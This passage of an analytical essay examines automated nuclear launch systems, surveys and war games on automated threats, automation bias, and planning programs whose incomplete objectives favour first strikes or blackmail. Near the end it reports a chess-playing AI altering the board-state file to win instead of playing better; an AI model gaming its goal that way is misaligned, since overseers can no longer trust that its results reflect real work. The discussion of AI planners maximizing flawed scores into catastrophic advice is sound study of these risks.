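### Whether anybody should be able to stop it

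A commitment to retaliate is strongest when nobody can undo it, but then nobody can stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. Any override therefore weakens deterrence somewhat, and the threshold model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a fully automatic system would retaliate after 90 per cent of real attacks. If officers in a bunker had to agree, and refused half the time, the figure would fall to 45 per cent. That is far more than deterrence requires in calm times, but slightly below the threshold of about 46 per cent in the crisis example.

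In return, the officers would also stop half of the false triggers. To do better, they would have to tell real triggers from false ones, which would be hard while cut off in a bunker. A submarine crew could do this much more easily because it can listen for several days. Time to check makes an override more selective, so it can reduce false triggers without giving up as much retaliation.

The form of the override also matters. A broken radio link could have led to a launch under the countdown that the Soviet military rejected, but it would not do so in a system that fires only when somebody agrees. If leaders could cancel retaliation from outside the system, an enemy could try to block it by forging the cancellation code or threatening the people who hold it.

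Having an override does not guarantee that people will use it in time. A War on the Rocks article cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The pilots could in principle switch off the faulty function, but they did not regain control of the aircraft. The article also warns that an outsider might hack an automated launch system to start a war between two enemies, and that people would understand a machine-learning system less well than Perimeter's fixed rules.

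The political scientist Nathan Orlando goes further and treats human hesitation as a part of deterrence worth keeping. His article *Salvific User Error* appeared in *Survival* 68.2 (April-May 2026). According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he accepts that the great attraction of a dead-hand system is certainty, since the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command network failed, and that warning times could shrink to three minutes. But he argues that deterrence needs time and the ability to reconsider. Doubt, fear and caution have repeatedly kept people from acting on false alarms, he says, and AI performs poorly in situations unlike those it has encountered before.

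Orlando relies on his historical examples more than they justify. He believes Soviet commanders would almost certainly have launched in 1983 if Petrov had passed on the warning, but radar might have contradicted the warning first. His general point doesn't depend on that claim. In several false alarms, people dismissed a reading because it made no sense, and a program would have needed a rule for each case.

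Orlando ends by arguing that the mere suspicion of automation strengthens deterrence. No state can be sure that its rivals have kept AI out of their launch decisions, even if all of them sign a ban, so an attacker must allow for the possibility that retaliation will be automatic and unrestrained by conscience. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader who seems slightly unhinged makes more believable threats. If he is right, a state gets some of the benefit of a dead-hand system without building one, and building one adds mainly danger. But an enemy who fears that a machine may fire by itself also has a reason to raise its estimate of *s*, and in a crisis this could cancel the gain in deterrence.

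### One automated side or two

If either of two hostile states launched by mistake, the other would probably retaliate. So if one state has an automated launch system with a false-trigger rate of 0.05 per cent a year, both live with that risk, and it rises to nearly 0.10 per cent if the other state has one too.

The benefits may not double in the same way. The second state may already have submarines that make its retaliation nearly certain, so automation would do little to deter an attack. If its machine cut the yearly chance of attack by only 0.01 percentage points, false triggers would have to stay below one in 10,000 years for the benefit to outweigh the risk. This is one reason a dead-hand system might suit Russia better than the United States, which keeps more of its deterrent at sea. ChinaTalk reports a similar conclusion from its interview with former American officials, that Russia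 needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

One side's system could also trigger the other's. If the first fired by mistake and its missiles destroyed the other side's command centres, the second would detect real nuclear explosions and dead communication links, and would retaliate as designed. If people were in charge on the second side, survivors might at least recognise that the launch was small or accidental and hold back. The danger could begin before any launch, because each government might switch on its own system when it learned that the other had done so.

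Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, repeats that states which doubt their second-strike capability are the most likely to take such risks, and adds that automating nuclear forces would be most dangerous early on, before anybody has much experience of how the systems fail. People often think a new technology works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. Later, after it has become reliable, they may trust it too little. Warning systems would be slow to leave the early stage, because designers have no record of real nuclear attacks and must train them on simulated ones.

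Horowitz acknowledges that awareness of these dangers could make governments more careful, but he stresses that there is too little evidence yet to say which tendency will prevail. The Institute for Law & AI says more states might build dead-hand systems if advanced AI seemed able to disable nuclear arsenals, or if drones made it easy to assassinate a president. States could also give launch authority to more people, which would protect their ability to retaliate without relying on a machine but would make unauthorised use harder to prevent.

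The states with the strongest motive to automate may be the least able to do it safely. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack is likely to have few weapons, poor early warning and vulnerable communications. Such a government would gain the most deterrence from a dead-hand system, but its unreliable sensors and communication links would also make false triggers more likely.

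## Experiments on how people respond to automated nuclear threats and advice

The deterrence argument for automation assumes that people find an automatic threat harder to dismiss than one a leader still has to carry out. Surveys in Britain partly support this. Members of the public thought a nuclear strike more likely when a computer controlled the launch. Members of Parliament did not, though fewer of them were willing to defy an automated threat. In war games, some teams of human players chose automation after learning that an enemy could disable their nuclear command network. Other experiments tested how readily people accept a machine's advice.

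### A Russian threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British respondents to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. The two political scientists registered their predictions before collecting data.

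An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), *Out of the Loop*, compares three forms of Putin's threat:

- **Ambiguous.** Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russia's warning systems could detect it. He does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, with Putin deciding.** Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Putin makes the final decision.
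- **Explicit, with a computer deciding.** The threat is the same, but an AI system will launch the weapon automatically if the warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the launch system is on.

Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they would support British forces crossing it. The estimate measures the threat's credibility, and the rating measures its effectiveness.

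### What the public and the politicians answered

The first survey, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public. All read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read each of the two explicit threats. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous threat to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent, and people also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not forbidden.

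On average, people who read that a computer would decide put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. In the computer group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the Putin group. But between 42 and 47 per cent of people still supported crossing it, depending on which version they read.

The survey's wording, that a computer "rather than Putin" would have the last word, may have exaggerated the contrast, because a real system might include an override. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey with about 1,060 people, without the sentences about who made the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

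For the third survey, in October 2024, the polling company YouGov questioned 117 members of Parliament, using the softer wording. Because the group was small, every member read all the versions, with the two explicit threats in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent with Putin deciding and 39.1 per cent with a computer deciding. Automation therefore added almost nothing to the threat's credibility, but support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when a computer would decide.

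| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Automated threat's wording | Computer has the last word | No statement about the last word | No statement about the last word |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Effect on support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
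| Effect on perceived chance of an accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Automation did not make the threat more credible to the politicians, and the small sample is probably not the reason. The survey detected a difference of less than four points between the ambiguous threat and Putin's explicit one, so it would very likely have detected an effect as large as the 12-point one found among the public. The result on crossing the line is less certain, because nine per cent of 117 is only about ten people.

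It is puzzling that politicians were more reluctant to defy the computer's threat when they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it, and so backed away from the worst outcome. Members may also have thought that an unprecedented automatic system would give them a better excuse for retreating. The surveys did not test either explanation. Seeing both versions side by side may also have led members to treat the computer as the more serious case because they thought that was the expected answer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little distortion of this kind in similar surveys.

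### What the threat costs the side that makes it

In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous. They also made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Putin would therefore gain leverage in the crisis but face a better-armed Britain later. Handing the decision to a computer did not significantly strengthen these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is because any explicit threat already made fear of Russia high, leaving little room for the answers to change.

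Automation did make the public more afraid of an accident. People put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO respected the red line, over 13 percentage points higher when a computer was in charge. Politicians' estimates barely differed, at 26.3 per cent for Putin and 28.2 per cent for the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a state would do before it relied on such a system. But 28 per cent is still high, and the politicians may simply have thought that Russian forces under human control were almost as prone to accidents.

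Fear of accidents could strengthen or weaken the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it might persuade the target to give way. In the threshold model of deterrence, however, fear of being struck first makes attack more attractive. If the public's extra 13 points counted as fear of this kind, then under the invented values used in that model, the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence would rise by about 12 points, cancelling almost all of the gain in credibility.

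These two predictions differ in what the target can do about the danger. If NATO gave way, it would keep its aircraft away from sensors that might misread them, although the machine would still be on. A government that believed it could destroy the machine before it fired might prefer to attack. The survey did not offer respondents that choice.

### From a survey answer to a real deterrent

The computer in the Estonia scenario differs from a dead-hand system because it protects a conquest and would start a nuclear war in response to conventional missiles or aircraft. A dead-hand system threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack. That threat is easier to believe even when people are in charge, so automating it may add less credibility. But an attacker might hope to kill those people before they can retaliate, and automation would then matter more. Schwartz and Horowitz leave that case to future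 research.

The survey also told respondents that the machine existed and was running, but a real government would have to convince its enemies of this. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), by the same researchers, points out that no state is likely to show an enemy its launch software, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. States would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim could bring some of the leverage without the danger. As a rough guide, if people adjusted their estimates in proportion to their belief in the claim, a claim they thought 50% likely to be true would add about six points instead of twelve.

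Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating their own launch decisions. Their surveys measured what people think of a threat, so they provide no evidence about whether an automated launch system would be safe. A system that mistook every passing aircraft for an attack would be certain to carry out its threat, but it would also fire when nobody had attacked.

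A survey also cannot reproduce a crisis. Respondents had no advisers, no new intelligence and no risk of dying if they chose badly. Members of Parliament are closer to power than the general public, but few would take part in a decision about nuclear war, and most are not specialists. The survey is better evidence that automation can change how people see a threat than it is of how much a cabinet under pressure would concede.

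### War games with a vulnerable command network

War games are closer to a real decision because players have to agree on a plan. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game played by 580 people in 115 teams over about two years, mostly at universities and military colleges. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Many players had military, government or academic experience, and about 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

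The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about nuclear command and control. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a hidden way into the enemy's command network that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. A third group had an exploit and also learned that the enemy had one, while a control group had no exploit and was not told of an enemy one.

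In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled there. No team used nuclear weapons, although a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the harsher scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. 81 per cent of teams went on nuclear alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used by 21 per cent of teams that had the exploit but were not vulnerable, and by 11 per cent of those that had it and were also vulnerable. No team without an exploit used them.

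Only about ten teams, or 9 per cent, used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance. The evidence linking nuclear use to the exploit is stronger. If half the teams held an exploit and it made no difference to nuclear use, the chance that all ten teams that used nuclear weapons would have held one is about 1 in 1,000.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the danger to overconfidence. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's. In the harsher scenario, more than four in five teams with an exploit used it, and just over 30 per cent of teams without one included an imaginary exploit in their plans. Many teams combined the exploit with counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear forces. They expected the exploit to hold off retaliation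 while air strikes or special forces destroyed the weapons.

Vulnerable teams were more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams were vulnerable and had no exploit, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the harsher one thought the weakness had led to nuclear restraint. Some players doubted that their weapons would work. This caution goes against a common fear that a state with a weak command network will rush to fire first.

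However, many vulnerable teams tried to solve the problem with predelegation or automation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another intended to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The players had no actual machine and did not have to show that one would be safe, so their plans are evidence of what tempted them, not of what a government would build. This fits Horowitz's expectation that states will take more risks with automation when they doubt their second-strike capability.

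One team authorized lower-ranking commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. Most teams with an exploit made that kind of attack in the harsher scenario, often because they thought it less likely to escalate than bombing. The teams submitted their plans without facing a live opponent, but if the two sides had met, a cyberattack meant to prevent nuclear war could have started one. The team with the retaliation order intended to tell its enemy about it, which the Soviet Union failed to do with Perimeter.

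The game's main weakness as a model of escalation is that teams had no opponent whose next move they had to answer. The researchers also made the exploit much more powerful than they thought likely in reality, because earlier studies had rarely found that cyber operations changed behaviour and they wanted to see whether an extreme version would. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later review, describes the assumptions in this field as contradictory.

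An advantage of the games over surveys is that players had to persuade each other. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A president on the phone with only a briefing officer would have no colleagues to stop him this way.

### Accepting a machine's advice

Even if a state never let a machine launch anything, automation bias could lead people to approve whatever the machine recommended. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice because it comes from a machine. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting and varied whether help came from a person or an AI system and how competent the helper was said to be.

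People with the least experience with AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overrate their understanding. The task's difficulty and the helper's supposed competence also affected the answers.

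If officers and leaders follow the same pattern, a short course on a new system could make them worse at checking it, because they would gain confidence before they understood how it fails. The Patriot crew's training may have had this effect in 2003. But Horowitz and Kahn tested ordinary adults, who risked nothing by answering wrongly. Their paper cites research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so people making a nuclear decision might distrust the system too much instead.

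Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They concluded that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that better training, design and procedures can reduce it. Such accidents involve real danger, unlike the survey experiments, but investigators have to infer afterwards what the operators were thinking.

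People may also misjudge how they would behave. Field describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, then told the researchers that there had been other evidence when there had not. An officer could sincerely promise to check a computer's advice, fail to do so, and remember having checked. A rule that an officer must confirm an attack independently would be safer if the launch procedure could not continue until he had recorded which separate sensor he consulted.

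Too much distrust of computers can also be dangerous. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, an officer who had learned to doubt every computer might have dismissed NORAD's own display, which correctly showed no attack.

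## How a program set to win a nuclear war could choose a dangerous plan

A planning program recommends the plan that scores highest on its objective function, the quantity its designers have set it to maximize. That quantity may leave out something important. If it is the number of missile silos destroyed, two plans that destroy the same silos score the same, even if one would kill ten million more people. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. Advice based on such an incomplete score is one way this could happen.

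### Sharing out warheads among targets

Military planners have long used mathematics to decide how many weapons to aim at each target. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard formula. With one type of weapon, it becomes

expected value destroyed = sum over all targets of *v*(1 − (1 − *p*)ˣ),

where *v* is the value of a target, *p* is the chance that one warhead destroys it, and *x* is the number of warheads aimed at it. A target survives only if every warhead fails, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)ˣ.

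Suppose each warhead has a probability *p* of 0.8 of destroying its target, and a planner has three warheads for two targets, worth 100 and 30 points. The first warhead aimed at the larger target gains 80 points on average. A second gains only 16, because it matters only if the first fails, and a third gains about 3. On the smaller target, the first warhead gains 24 points and the second about 5. The three largest gains are 80, 24 and 16, so the best plan sends two warheads to the larger target and one to the smaller, for a total of 120. Sending all three to the larger target would score about 99.

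With 300 warheads and 100 targets, the number of possible plans has more than 90 digits, so no computer can check them all. Hugh Everett, a physicist who worked on weapons evaluation at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Washington, published a shortcut. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, puts a price on each warhead, called a multiplier and written λ, and then maximises

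value destroyed − λ × (number of warheads used).

The planner can now treat each target separately and add warheads as long as the next one gains more than the penalty for using it. At a penalty of 20 per warhead, each of the two targets in the example gets one warhead. At a penalty of 10, the larger target gets a second, which uses all three available. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) describes the routine: guess a penalty, find the best plan at that penalty, compare the number of warheads used with the number available, and try again. Everett had proved that a plan found this way is the best possible for the number of warheads it uses.

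Sometimes no price per warhead leads to a plan that uses the right number of warheads. If a target's defences would stop the first two warheads, for example, the best plan may jump from sending none to sending three as the price falls. Brooks and Geoffrion note that such gaps are common but that a plan that comes close to the right number is often good enough.

Everett calls the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution to the problem as the planner has written it. This does not show that 100 and 30 are the right values, or that anyone should attack the two targets.

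Current methods have the same limit. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) divides targets among several weapon platforms, using an objective that combines the value of the surviving targets with the cost of the weapons. Norkin's objectives are similar, and none of these objectives include the enemy's response. That is reasonable for Norkin's purpose of protecting infrastructure from air attack, because shooting down one more incoming aircraft will not start a war. After a nuclear strike, however, the enemy's response could matter more than anything the strike destroyed.

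### A first strike that wins on paper

In an invented exchange, two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and each missile carries three warheads. One side fires 60 missiles and aims two warheads at each of 90 enemy silos, because the other ten are out of reach. With *p* still at 0.8, each targeted silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving, so on average 3.6 of the 90 survive. The victim then has an average of 13.6 missiles left, with about 41 warheads, while the attacker has 40 missiles with 120 warheads.

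Suppose a program scores each plan by the number of its own side's surviving warheads minus the number of the enemy's. Striking first scores +79. Waiting scores 0 if the enemy does not attack and −79 if it does. Striking first therefore always scores higher than waiting, so the program would recommend it even if the enemy had no intention of attacking.

A worse plan would score even higher on the same objective. If the attacker fired one warhead at each silo instead of two, it would have 210 warheads left and the victim would have 84, a balance of +126. The score would rise even though the victim could fire back with twice as many warheads.

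The first strike looks good because each missile carries several warheads. The attacker uses 180 warheads and destroys about 259. If every missile carried just one, the attacker would destroy only 0.8 of an enemy warhead on average for each one used, and waiting would look better under the same objective. Geist and Lohn note in their RAND paper that Western theorists generally consider large silo missiles with many warheads destabilising for this reason. Such missiles are ideal for a first strike and vulnerable to one. Russia once planned to abandon them but is investing in a new one, the Sarmat.

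### Counting the warheads that come back

A more careful designer might subtract 10 points for each warhead that the enemy fires back at the program's own country. Assume that after the first strike each side fires everything it has left. Striking first then scores 79 − 408 = −329. Waiting scores 0 if no attack comes, and −79 − 1,200 = −1,279 if one does. If *q* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, striking first is the better choice only when

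−329 > −1,279*q*,

which means that *q* must be above about 26 per cent.

If each side also has 100 warheads on submarines that the enemy cannot hit, the threshold rises to about 58 per cent. A side that strikes first now faces about 141 warheads in retaliation, while a side that waits and is attacked faces 220. Waiting becomes more attractive because a first strike can no longer prevent most of the retaliation.

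This version still leaves out the 180 warheads that land on a country's silos when the enemy strikes first, although they would spread fallout over its people. Including them makes a first strike look better, lowering the thresholds to 11 and 33 per cent, because this harm happens only if the enemy goes first. The thresholds rise above 90 per cent if the program also counts the warheads its own side lands on the enemy.

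| Warheads that cost 10 points each | Striking first pays if *q* is above (silo missiles only) | Striking first pays if *q* is above (with submarines) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays at any *q*, even zero | Pays at any *q*, even zero |
| Those fired at the program's own country after the first strike | 26% | 58% |
| All that land on its own country | 11% | 33% |
| All that land on either country | 95% | 97% |

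The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the forces are the same throughout each column. The rows differ in whose losses the designer decided to include.

The program's advice also depends on *q*, which no sensor can measure. Analysts or another program must estimate it from intelligence about the enemy's intentions. With only silo missiles, the threshold is 26 per cent, so the program would advise waiting if the estimate were 20 per cent and attacking if it were 30 per cent. A false alarm or a misread exercise could easily raise the estimate by that much. The enemy can do the same calculation, so each side's fear can raise the other's estimate of *q*.

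The recommendation also depends on smaller technical assumptions. The allocation formula assumes that the two warheads aimed at a silo succeed or fail independently, but they might fail together, for instance if the planner has the silo's position wrong. If they always succeeded or failed together, 84 warheads would come back instead of 41, and the 26 per cent threshold would rise to 65 per cent. A program that wrongly assumed independence would recommend a first strike at any *q* between those two thresholds, when it should recommend waiting. The example also assumes that the victim waits for the warheads to land. A country that launched on warning would leave empty silos for the attacker to hit and could send back up to 300 warheads.

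*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simpler general rule. A first strike is worth making only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is negligible, a 90 per cent chance of success requires a prize of about 111, and a 10 per cent chance requires one of 9,000. This supports the point about submarines. But the rule assumes that a country that waits is safe, so it leaves out the fear of being struck first, which is what makes the exchange example so sensitive.

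### What "winning" has meant

A government that asks a program how to win must define winning, and strategists have never agreed on a definition. In one tradition, a country wins if it achieves its aims and survives the war able to recover. This tradition sees counterforce attacks as a way to limit damage. In the exchange example without submarines, a country is hit by 41 warheads if it strikes first, compared with 120 if the enemy does.

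The best-known statement of this view is *Victory Is Possible*, a 1980 *Foreign Policy* article by Colin Gray and Keith Payne. They argued that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet Union while limiting its own losses enough to recover. They thought counterforce strikes, civil defence, and missile and air defences could hold American deaths to about 20 million. They also wanted to destroy the Soviet state's ability to govern.

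Gray and Payne's case depended partly on America's promises to its allies. As Geist and Lohn explain, mutual assured destruction discouraged a Soviet attack on the United States but made it harder to believe that Washington would risk its own cities for Western Europe. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. Gray and Payne thought that a president with a plausible way to survive the war could make credible threats.

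In the exchange example, such a victory would depend on whether the enemy has submarines. Without them, the enemy fires back 41 warheads. If each kills 500,000 people, an assumed round figure, about 20 million die, which matches Gray and Payne's figure. With submarines, the enemy fires back 141 warheads and kills about 70 million. A program with a limit of 25 million deaths would approve the attack in the first case and reject it in the second, so undercounting the enemy's submarines could lead it to approve an attack it would otherwise reject.

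Critics doubted that the damage could be limited. Spurgeon Keeny and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had both advised American governments on arms control, argued in *MAD versus NUTS* (1981) that neither doctrine nor weapons could free the two populations from being hostages to each other. The historian Michael Howard asked what the war in such scenarios was supposed to be about. The same question applies to a planning program that scores plans by warheads and casualties, because its score includes no political aim and therefore no point at which the fighting should stop.

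An attack on the enemy's government may also kill the only people who could agree to end the war. In the Soviet case, it could have helped to meet Perimeter's conditions for a launch as well. A program that gave leadership bunkers a high value as targets and did not account for either risk would count their destruction only as a gain.

Counterforce has become more tempting as sensors have improved. Horowitz and colleagues write that the main obstacle has been finding mobile missiles and submarines and tracking them long enough to hit them. AI might help with this. But in RAND modelling that Geist and Lohn describe, a launcher could drive away while the warhead was in flight, even if the attacker knew exactly where it had been. With a ten-minute flight, the attacker would need three large Trident warheads, or five smaller ones, to cover one launcher. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired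 from nearby would be enough.

A program that tried to save warheads would therefore favour moving missiles close to the enemy's border. Geist and Lohn warn that an attacker who did this would have only a few minutes at a time in which to strike and would feel pressure to do so, while the enemy might conclude that it had to fire its own missiles or lose them. The allocation formula counts the warheads saved but not the fear that the deployment causes.

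### An adviser that commanders trust

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops in 2017, where 15 to 19 people discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. They thought it reasonable to expect that by then a program would play parts of military war games better than any human. Commanders would probably come to treat its suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers, a trust that Geist and Lohn call "potentially unjustified".

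Success in games with fixed rules and a clear winner shows that a program is good at raising a score, but not that anybody has written the right score for a nuclear war. Nobody can check the program's advice against a real nuclear exchange, though Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have the same problem. Some workshop participants who had worked on earlier attempts to build programs to advise on nuclear war had been uneasy about the programs' poor performance and inability to consider the emotional and ethical side of a decision.

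An enemy could also exploit a program whose reasoning it understood. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who finds a pattern of launches that the program classifies as safe even while the missiles are on their way. In terms of the exchange example, the attacker would be keeping *q* artificially low.

The study also suggests that a well-tested advisory program could reduce human error. A state might even share the program with its enemy so that both knew which acts would lead to escalation, but the enemy might then do everything short of the threshold. Participants disagreed, apparently along generational lines, about whether leaders would let a computer influence such decisions at all. The findings are informed opinions from workshops with about 50 places in total, held before modern language models existed, so they are useful for identifying dangers but cannot show how likely those dangers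 are.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) devote only one sentence of *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* to a more specific version of this worry. They imagine that a planning AI "chooses a dangerous plan to 'win' a nuclear war", which could involve a doomsday weapon, blackmail or a pre-emptive strike. They don't explain how this would happen or estimate its probability. They also list the case under accidental nuclear war and compare it to Perimeter, which confuses bad advice from a planning AI with a false trigger.

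An incomplete objective can lead a program to any of the plans that Turchin and Denkenberger name. The exchange example shows how it can favour a pre-emptive strike. A program that scored only the strength of deterrence might choose a doomsday weapon, because the score would leave out what happens if the weapon goes off by mistake. Blackmail can look attractive for a similar reason. Suppose a nuclear threat has a 95 per cent chance of winning a concession worth 50 points and a 5 per cent chance of causing a war that loses 1,000 points. The threat scores +47.5 if the program counts only concessions, but −2.5 if it also counts the war.

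### Better objectives, human reviewers and human errors

Designers can avoid the crudest mistakes by writing a better objective. Norkin's models can include fixed limits, such as a minimum chance of hitting an important target, and a nuclear planning program could have limits too. A rule that excluded every first strike would be safer than a penalty for casualties, because no estimate of *q*, however high, could outweigh it. But a government that wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first would not accept the rule, and the rule would not stop the program from recommending blackmail.

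Designers can also allow for an enemy who reacts. Pugh (1964), at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, extended Everett's method to missile defences by assuming that the attacker would optimise against whatever defence it found. His method found the best attack exactly and the best defence approximately. The enemy in such a model pursues the goal the designer gave it, but a real enemy may be frightened, misinformed or pursuing a different goal.

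Putting the objective into words does not solve the problem. Some tests of language models build the same bias into their instructions or rules. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a prompt in which leaders expect a "WIN" and a nuclear launch wins at once. One scenario in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) states that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In *Age of LLM* (2026), moves are secret and simultaneous, so a player can launch and win before the loser knows that an attack is coming. An AI system may also meet a sensible-looking goal in a way nobody intended. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that a model told to beat a strong chess program sometimes altered the file recording the position of the pieces instead of finding better moves.

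A second reply is that officers would review the plan before anybody acted on it. Horowitz and colleagues call such human-machine teamwork "no panacea". They cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated system made more mistakes, and sometimes followed it against their own training. Army investigators also found that automation bias was present throughout American Patriot units in 2003, which strengthens the case that the shootdowns that year were more than isolated errors.

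Reviewing a plan is harder than checking a radar warning, because there may be no wrong figure to find. An officer who recalculated the +79 in the exchange example would get the same result. He would have a better chance of spotting the problem if the program had to show how its advice changed with each assumption, as the table of thresholds does. He could then see that the case for attacking depended on leaving out the submarines, or on an estimate of *q* that somebody had raised the day before.

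The first American nuclear war plans and the Soviet RYAN program, which looked for signs of a Western attack, suggest that human planners have also pursued the wrong measure or misjudged an enemy's intentions. AI therefore did not create the problem of incomplete objectives. But a computer program can compare far more plans than a human staff can, which makes scoring errors more dangerous. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the top plan ranks first because of an error in its favour. Suppose that every available plan has a true value of zero, and that the estimated scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten plans will score about 15 points on average, and the best of 1,000 will score about 32.

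AI might still improve on human judgement. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that AI advisers could cause rapid, unintended escalation if they are unreliable or inclined towards conflict. They add that a robust system could avoid some human errors by considering more information and more outcomes, and by being accurate about its own uncertainty. Accuracy about uncertainty would help most in the exchange example. If the evidence supported only a range for *q* of 10 to 40 per cent, a program that reported the range would show that it had no firm basis for recommending an attack, while one that reported a single estimate of 28 per cent would put *q* just over the threshold.

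## What earlier computer planners and warning models recommended

In 1960 American planners wrote a nuclear war plan by setting a required level of damage for each target and adding weapons until they expected to reach it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, later ran a computer model that treated Soviet weakness as a sign that an American attack might be coming. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation wrote programs that played the American and Soviet leaders in simulated wars. None of these could launch a weapon, so they could affect a real war only through the people who used them.

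### The first American war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the first American plan to combine the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army. Its first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. A joint staff under General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC), wrote it at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska.

The plan's aim came from a secret study that Eisenhower had ordered. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) says the study compared attacks on military targets, on cities and on both, and found that only attacking both would let the United States "prevail". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, noted that prevailing in this sense required killing more than a third of the Soviet population.

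The planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets. They cut these to 3,729 installations, then grouped neighbouring installations around 1,060 aim points, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

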